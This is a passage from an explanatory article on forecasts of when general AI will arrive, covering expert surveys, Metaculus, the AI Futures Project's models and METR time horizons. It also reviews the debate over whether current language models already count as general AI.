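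The remaining possibility is that something non-physical affects the brain and that no machine could reproduce it. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical. But his argument requires only intelligent behaviour, and he saw little evidence that anything non-mechanical produces it.

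## Expert surveys and dated forecasts of general AI

The theory of self-improvement does not give a date for general AI. Forecasters have still been proposing dates for more than a century, and several of those dates have passed.

### The record of dated predictions

In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He had noticed that coal output kept doubling, generalized this into a law, and applied the law to thought. Later forecasters tied their dates to machines. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count Adams among the forerunners whom most histories of the singularity leave out.

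| Forecaster | Year | Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams | 1909 | Infinitely fast progress by 2025 | Failed |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine in the 20th century, more likely than not | Failed |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010 | Failed |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
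| Hans Moravec | 1998 | Human-level AI by 2040, and far beyond it by 2050 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, the Singularity by 2045 | Open |

Good gave his forecast only better-than-even odds, so its failure is fairly weak evidence against him. The failure of the roboticist Moravec's forecast is more instructive. He estimated that a brain performs about ten trillion calculations a second and worked out when supercomputers would match it. They passed that speed in the early 2000s, ahead of his schedule, but nobody had software that could use it to produce intelligence. His revised date allowed another 30 years to develop the software.

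Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and it did not arrive before 2005. In 2024, Kurzweil repeated his forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. The first of those dates is three years away, though some claim that general AI already exists.

### Kurzweil's curve and Kelly's objection

Kurzweil expects each new technology to follow a steeper S-curve than the one it replaces, so that progress across the whole series stays exponential. To date his forecasts, he tracked how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. He estimated that simulating the functions of a brain takes about 10^16 calculations per second, expected $1,000 to buy that capacity by around 2020, and allowed until 2029 for the software to be developed. He chose 2045 for the Singularity because he expected the machine intelligence created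 in that year to be about a billion times greater than all the human intelligence of 2005.

The date of the Singularity depends on the chosen threshold of a billion times human intelligence. If capacity doubles every year, lowering the threshold to a million times brings the date forward by about ten years.

Kurzweil also published a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the wait until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, which approaches a wait of zero at the present day. The writer Kevin Kelly objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that a chart built this way puts the singularity "now" whenever somebody draws it. A chart drawn in 1900 would have had the telegraph and the telephone as its most recent milestones,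 and its line would have pointed to 1900.

Some arithmetic supports Kelly. Suppose the waits between milestones do shrink in proportion to the time left before a singularity, and that the singularity is 40 years away. A milestone from a billion years ago is then a billion and 40 years away from it, which looks the same as a billion on such a chart. Only milestones from the last century or so would sit visibly off the line. Almost all of the history on the chart is therefore useless for deciding whether the singularity is due today or in 40 years. The answer depends on the last few milestones, where the choice of what to include is most arbitrary.

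Critics accused Kurzweil of picking convenient milestones, so he plotted lists from 15 other sources and got much the same line. But the people who compiled those lists presumably also remembered recent events in more detail than ancient ones. Kelly's objection doesn't apply to the forecasts based on computing power, which come from a different curve. Those forecasts fall short for the same reason Moravec's first one failed, which is that they estimate when the hardware will be ready but don't establish when the software will be.

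### Surveys of researchers up to 2024

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in two conferences, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. They asked for the year by which a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

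Only 170 of the 549 people the pollsters approached replied. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of those came from conferences the pollsters ran, and that people who answer such a survey probably take AGI seriously already. Bostrom had rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys instead, but Fisher and Severini think he may only have collected the same beliefs from people who had absorbed them earlier. The breakdown by group suggests a moderate bias. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among respondents from the conference on general AI and 2050 among the 100 most-cited researchers, though only 29 of those 100 replied.

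AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran larger surveys. In one published in 2017, it asked authors from two leading machine-learning conferences to rate the chance that a version of the intelligence-explosion argument was "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

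| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of the respondents leaned against the argument, and more than a quarter leaned towards it. They were judging a strong claim, with a fixed multiple and a deadline, so someone who expected a slower feedback loop could reasonably have answered "unlikely".

In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in top AI venues. Some forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

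An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be almost the same, yet they are 69 years apart. The most likely explanation is that "task" brings to mind a short, separate piece of work, while "occupation" brings to mind a surgeon or a teacher, with all the judgement and responsibility of the job. Respondents in the occupations group had also just thought about several specific jobs, including one that they expected to be among the last to be automated.

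Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for "every task" moved from 2060 to 2047. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, lists this among the signs that forecasts are getting shorter. The wording stayed the same, so the change may well be real. But changing one word of the question moved the date about five times as far, to 2116, so neither year should be called the date when researchers expect general AI.

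### Expert panels and Metaculus in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly polls experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions). In spring 2026, its researchers asked in which year more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the definition required AI to outperform the top tenth of human experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

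The share of experts who rated "technology of the century" as the most likely outcome for AI grew from 38% in the panel's first round to 53%. But the survey closed on 11 May 2026, before some of the year's largest advances, so 2050 may already no longer reflect what the panel believes.

Wording also causes trouble in another LEAP question, in which panellists had to match the world of 2030 to a slow, moderate or rapid scenario of AI progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) argued that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. If so, panellists who expected much less had no accurate answer to choose, and a high vote for "slow" would overstate how much progress they expected.

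The forecasting site Metaculus instead lets anyone help forecast when an AI will pass a list of tests. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, required a single system to meet every criterion. One is a two-hour Turing test by text, images and audio. According to Manifold, a prediction market with a matching question, the judges in this test actively try to expose the machine. The system must also average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, so an AI that could replace every office worker but could not build the car would fail.

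In early 2025 the Metaculus median was April 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038. The median had moved to October 2033 by October 2025, then back to September 2032 by March 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. It had become more than two decades earlier after 2022, so the move to a later date during 2025 is odd, given how quickly AI was improving. Forecasters may have been thinking harder about the question's robotics requirement, but the reason can't be determined from the median alone. A companion question with easier tests, about a "weakly general" system, had a median of August 2027 in October 2025, six years earlier than the harder question's.

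### How a model turns a trend into a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, bases its forecast dates on an explicit model. It became known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the scenario followed the path its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median. Co-author Eli Lifland had a median forecast of 2030 for a superhuman coder.

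In their later model, the main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simplified version that needs only three numbers. It relies on "uplift", or how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. The calculation below uses Kokotajlo's figures.

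1. In August 2026, uplift is 2. Subtracting the engineers' own unaided speed of 1 leaves 1 as the contribution of AI.
2. An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so the contribution of AI has to reach 19.
3. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings.
4. Each doubling takes five months, so the milestone is about 21 months away, in May 2028.

The next table changes one number at a time, using other values from the same post.

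| Change | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04, the bottom of a measured range | Spring 2030 |
| The contribution of AI doubles every 2 months, as raw staff surveys imply | Spring 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

Of the three, present uplift moves the date most, by more than two and a half years between the lowest and highest figures. It is hard to estimate even though it is about the present. The measured range, 1.04 to 1.2, comes from a study that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, believes was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The highest figure comes from employees' opinions of their own productivity.

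The original model instead extrapolated time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Its weak point, as the AI Futures Project concedes, is that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether the trend is exponential or faster, which can greatly change the forecast date. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier.

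By August the group was also extrapolating AI companies' revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The full model then adds the feedback from AI research to AI progress.

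### Revisions since "AI 2027"

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the April revision mainly to faster growth in time horizons and the quality of new coding models. The November revision was far larger, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this milestone only a 50% chance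 of arriving before 2029. By November, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) thought it likely to arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would exist before 2028.

Their main reason was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, the model's probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been below 4%. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched the speed-up, and in those the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

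Filtering the simulations is reasonable, but the February date then comes from a small and extreme subset of simulations from a model that had just been badly wrong. The group said it had reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong. If the model's structure is at fault, the remaining simulations may match November's figure by chance and be wrong about everything after it.

The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli (2026) instead disputed the input, a sevenfold speed-up of each researcher's work that some calculations had used. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* argued that Anthropic had probably also given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. A sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models, which few of those researchers would probably accept. When OpenAI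 asked its own staff about this kind of trade-off, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Under the same model, that would make AI progress only 10–12% faster overall, although Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

A speed-up near that level would leave little reason to abandon the August dates, so the November forecast depends most on its assumption about how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI. The forecast for general AI also assumes that a system superhuman at AI research would soon master everything else. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence has no bearing on this second assumption. People who expect general AI to take decades often think that progress outside AI research will have to wait for data that is slow to collect.

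### Whether forecasting general AI is speculation

Critics who call these forecasts speculation usually point to the track record, which is poor in both directions. Good and Moravec gave dates that were too early, and more recent groups have given dates that were too late, at least for capabilities. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

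LEAP's experts did slightly better on a similar question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That forecast was on the right side of 50%, but spread evenly over 15 years it is only 4% a year, and OpenAI published its solution less than a year after the forecast appeared.

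Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and found the same pattern elsewhere. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Most forecasts were lower, yet AI had reached 94% by September.

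These errors undermine the assumption that a cautious forecast is a safe one, since by 2026 the people who expected slow progress had been at least as wrong as the enthusiasts. But the errors don't show that forecasts of general AI are too late by a similar margin. Mathematics is unusually easy to check by machine, and AI has improved fastest where checking is easy. Forecasters were also about right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

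A more serious complaint is that nobody agrees on what would count as success. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and gave no definition, so Lee asks how anyone will be able to judge it right or wrong. Metaculus has a checklist, but one of its items involves a model car. LEAP relies on the agreement of its own panel. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters predicted when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, and superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would do so by 2050. These last three methods can each produce a clear result, but forecasters for LEAP and the tournament are predicting what people will say.

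Fisher and Severini think the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mostly philosophical, and that technical knowledge cannot settle it. They identify three questions on which the sides disagree.

- Is intelligence possible outside biology, and could people recognise it?
- How far ahead can anyone usefully predict technology?
- Will innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold them back? If they do, growth runs away. If the two keep level, growth is steady, and if bottlenecks win, it stagnates.

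Their thesis fits the older debate well. The physicist Theodore Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data on milestones, thinks the trend is the middle of an S-curve, while Kurzweil considers it exponential and says that they differ only over how soon the curve will flatten. Until it does, it is hard to tell from the data who is right. The thesis also explains why some economists avoid long-range forecasts. Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of the economic effects of AI to ten years and doubted that anyone could say much about longer periods.

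It fits the argument of November 2026 much less well. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much computing power Anthropic gave to experiments and how much AI speeds up a researcher. Anthropic's records could resolve the first disagreement, and a controlled trial could largely resolve the second. Even predictions from curve-fitting can be proved wrong. Fisher and Severini themselves describe how Modis used an S-curve to predict that internet use would level off at around 72%, but it is now about 92% in the United States.

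They also go too far when they write that people who expect AGI soon must believe technology will keep growing exponentially. Human-level AI requires only that progress last long enough to reach it, though infinite or indefinite growth does require something like continued exponential progress. Their thesis is strongest against forecasts that run for decades and forecasts that leave "general" undefined.

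Forecasters looking a few years ahead can best answer the charge of speculation by publishing predictions that can be proved wrong along the way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%, but conceded that a predicted consolidation of China's AI projects had apparently not happened. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

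Such grades depend on what the graders measure. In November, after months of describing progress as behind the scenario, the same group calculated that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of it. Since August the group has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date would not count for or against the model if governments or companies slowed AI down.

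That condition matters because forecasts can change what they predict. Fisher and Severini worry that belief in imminent AGI is self-reinforcing, as companies and states race to be first. But Lifland and colleagues used their 2027 forecast to argue for an industry-wide pause, and if people listened, the forecast would help prevent what it predicted.

A policy that ignores general AI works only if general AI is far off, so planners who decline to forecast still rely on an assumption about when it will arrive. In a passage quoted in Briefly's *Forecast*, the modelers argue that people who study the trends will be less unprepared. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and also if it works only when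 everything happens in 2027. A range is therefore more useful than a median. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

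## Tests of whether general AI has already arrived

Some computer scientists and philosophers argue that general AI has already arrived, and they point to systems that the public uses. They reject the assumption, made by anyone who forecasts its arrival, that it is still to come.

### The case for "already here"

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that general AI had already arrived. They said the chatbots of the time, now several generations old, were general in five ways: the topics they covered, the tasks they performed, the kinds of input they accepted, the languages they handled, and their "instructability", or ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples, with no further training. They considered instructability especially important because a narrow system does only what its engineers planned, while an instructable one can attempt anything a user can describe.

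They compared the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. It was slow and unreliable by later standards, but historians count it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because of the range of programs it could run. By this reasoning, the models can have flaws and still be the first examples of general AI. But the claim covered only tasks that people can pose and answer in words and whose results someone can measure, which excludes a lot of office work because its results can't be measured.

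The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). He described the claim as one of many premature ones, going back to the 1960s, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently believed that a summer's work would solve computer vision.

A 2026 commentary in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, all of the University of California San Diego, went further. According to an account by the university's Erika Johnson, they argue that general intelligence requires both breadth, or ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within those domains. It does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like way of thinking or superhuman ability. They sort the evidence into three tiers.

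1. **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They concluded that the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that few people reach the third. In one Turing test, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem makes even the third tier seem closer.

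The four also answered common objections. Models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and biases too. Models have no body, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence. Employers want perfect reliability and instant learning, but those are commercial demands that no individual person meets. Chen put the conclusion this way: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." (LLMs are large language models.)

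The argument depends heavily on the words "individual humans". No human would pass a test that demanded every human skill, so it is fair to allow some gaps. But an accountant who can't do a surgeon's job could have trained as a surgeon, and can still learn an unfamiliar filing system in a week. If generality means being able to learn the skills one lacks, a list of current skills doesn't measure it.

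### What test results can prove

The most direct reply to the *Nature* commentary is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They accuse Chen and his co-authors of changing the definition. In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that high scores on fixed tests, which developers can train for, have replaced this idea of robust, flexible competence. They cite medical studies in which models became unstable when the test changed slightly, but stayed accurate when key inputs were missing, which suggests that the models were not using those inputs.

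Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already conceded that exam results can overstate a model's abilities. An employer can reasonably assume that a person who passes a law exam has a range of related skills, but a model that trained on very similar questions may have none of them.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone can't reveal intelligence, because different processes can produce the same output. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

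Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, illustrates the same worry with a puzzle. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners of a chessboard are removed. A fast program could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that the missing corners are the same colour. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover a board with 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Only the second method settles the question at once for a board of any size, but both give the right answer, so inferring the method from the answer is a fallacy.

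The logic is sound, but it supports making tests harder more than abandoning them. A bigger chessboard would expose the brute-force program, and ambiguous news sources did expose the models. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig usefully distinguish objections that can be tested from those that can't. A critic who says that a system's inner workings will make it fail somewhere is making a claim that can be checked, but if the critic requires certain inner workings whatever the system can do, no result could count in its favour.

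Some of those checks have gone against the critics. Roitblat wrote that models could report known solutions to problems that need insight but could not solve such problems when no answer was known. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted early AI proofs of open problems as fast recombination of existing techniques, and noted that some of the problems were merely obscure. The objection about obscurity does not apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is well known. The critics' complaint about reliability has held up much better, as results from ordinary work show.

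### Definitions with a score

Older tests for general AI were hard to score. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites Minsky's 1970 prediction of machines that would grease a car and play office politics, and the later "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Recent definitions are designed to give a numerical score.

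Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* grades systems against skilled adults. According to the encyclopedia text *artificial general intelligence* (2026), a "competent" AGI outperforms 50% of them on a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "expert" AGI 90%, a "virtuoso" AGI 99%, and a "superhuman" AGI 100%. The researchers rated the chatbots of 2023 as "emerging" AGI, comparable to unskilled people. They graded autonomy separately, from a tool under full human control to an independent agent, so a highly capable system need not act alone. The grade depends on which tasks make up the "wide range" and on whether a system must beat half the adults at each task or only on average.

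In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored models on ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, memory and vision, each worth ten points. The abilities came from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of tests on people. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, as one would expect of a system whose weights stay fixed once it is in use. Both models are now old, so the totals are out of date, but scoring each ability separately shows gaps that an overall average would hide.

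A third approach is to measure AI by the work it can do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman suggested asking a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million online, though Agüera y Arcas and Norvig doubted that capability should be judged by the ability to make money.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise earlier tests of AI's economic value for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 domains where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, quantitative trading and AI research itself. It deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for tracking the most advanced models, but a high score would be weak evidence that a model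 can do "most economically valuable work".

Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the models by the standards they apply to colleagues, on tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the test covered 11 tasks and six models. The two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks. In a later round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for an employee, though two of them led Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

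GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two, and its status depends on the definition.

| Definition | Is GPT-6.2 Astra general AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's five kinds of generality | Yes | Much weaker models qualified in 2023 |
| Chen and co-authors' expert tier | Yes | Weaker models qualified by early 2026 |
| DeepMind's "competent" level | Unclear | Depends on the choice of tasks and on whether an average is enough |
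| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Doubtful | Requires lasting memory of new experience |
| An employee's standard of work | No | Fell short on Epoch's tasks |

The model fell short at the first office that gave it a full trial, and anyone who calls it a general worker has to explain why. However, eleven tasks at one institute are a small sample, and Epoch's work is harder than many office jobs.

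### How METR measures time horizons

Forecasters like METR's time horizons partly because they give a number without setting a pass mark. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, most of which a program can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
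3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

If an agent's odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length, and its horizon is eight hours, the fitted curve gives these success rates.

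| Task length for a person | Odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The same agent has an 80% horizon of only two hours. Both figures measure how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gave the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The intervals overlap so much that these figures alone can't show which model was ahead. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because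 only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

The human times are uncertain for long tasks too. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, 31 tasks were eight hours or longer, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In a later note, METR (2026) says the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variation. If all the tasks take people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grows with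 task length, for instance because METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, could change the doubling time, but the reanalysis could not test for that.

Estimates of the doubling time for AI time horizons differ. Cotra puts it at a little over six months between 2019 and 2025, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. Doublings also don't all represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

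### What the horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The people it times know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new contractor two hours. Someone who knew the code might finish it much sooner. Most jobs also involve other people and produce results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole.

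Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work using OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, benchmark horizons were 33 times longer than the same models' real-work horizons at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google. His figures imply that OpenAI's real-work horizon was about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough because the benchmark horizons are extrapolated from Epoch's index and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take between 20 months and a little over two and a half years at the rates above.

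The method may also underestimate AI, because people fail some of these tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different horizon, the longest task at which AI is still more reliable than the people METR tested. On that measure, the doubling time is 1.9 months instead of 6.8, and AI reaches human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. The idea is reasonable, but it counts people who gave up or ran out of time as failures, and employees with later deadlines would often have kept working.

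In November, METR published new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America reports that they include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

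### Uneven ability

GPT-5 has a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours, meaning that it succeeds about 50% of the time on tasks that take people that long. That rate is an average over uneven results. In METR's analysis of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest. Researchers call this pattern "jagged", and METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

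The leading models' abilities are uneven in different ways. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics on Epoch's index but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Training methods explain much of why AI has surpassed experts in some areas and not others. Training that rewards high-scoring attempts works best when a computer can score thousands of them quickly, as it can with code and mathematics. Nobody can score research plans that quickly, because it may take a year to learn whether a plan is good. AI has therefore surpassed experts mostly in the areas that are easiest to test, so a list of benchmark results makes it look more general than it is.

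Unevenness also matters more in a job than in an exam. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, with nobody correcting its mistakes, it finishes the whole job correctly only about 60% of the time. If it can't do one of the steps at all, it can't finish the job, however well it does the other nine. So a model can outperform experts on most parts of a job and still be unable to replace the person who does it.

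### Whether people and machines share a scale

The unevenness revives an objection Müller raised against Kurzweil and Bostrom, that minds can't all be ranked on one scale of intelligence. If they can't, "human-level" may have no clear meaning for a machine.

Psychologists have evidence for a single scale of mental ability in people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and one common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models and found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation across five benchmarks and 19 models.

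That looks like a stronger general factor than people have, but much of it probably comes from comparing models of different ages, since later models are better at everything than early ones. A study that tested children aged 5 to 15 together would also find a very large common factor, because older children do better on every test. When Krakauer compared models from the same period on four benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 92% in 2023–24 to 64% after models trained to reason at length appeared in late 2024. This may mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the last group contained only four models, and he treats the result as provisional.

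Even a strong factor would not show that machines have what the tests measure in people. A large vocabulary suggests that a child is intelligent because bright children pick up words easily, but a model's designers determine its vocabulary, as Roitblat points out. *Defining Intelligence* concludes that current evidence supports "artificial achievement" better than artificial intelligence. By achievement it means skills already acquired, not the ability to acquire new ones.

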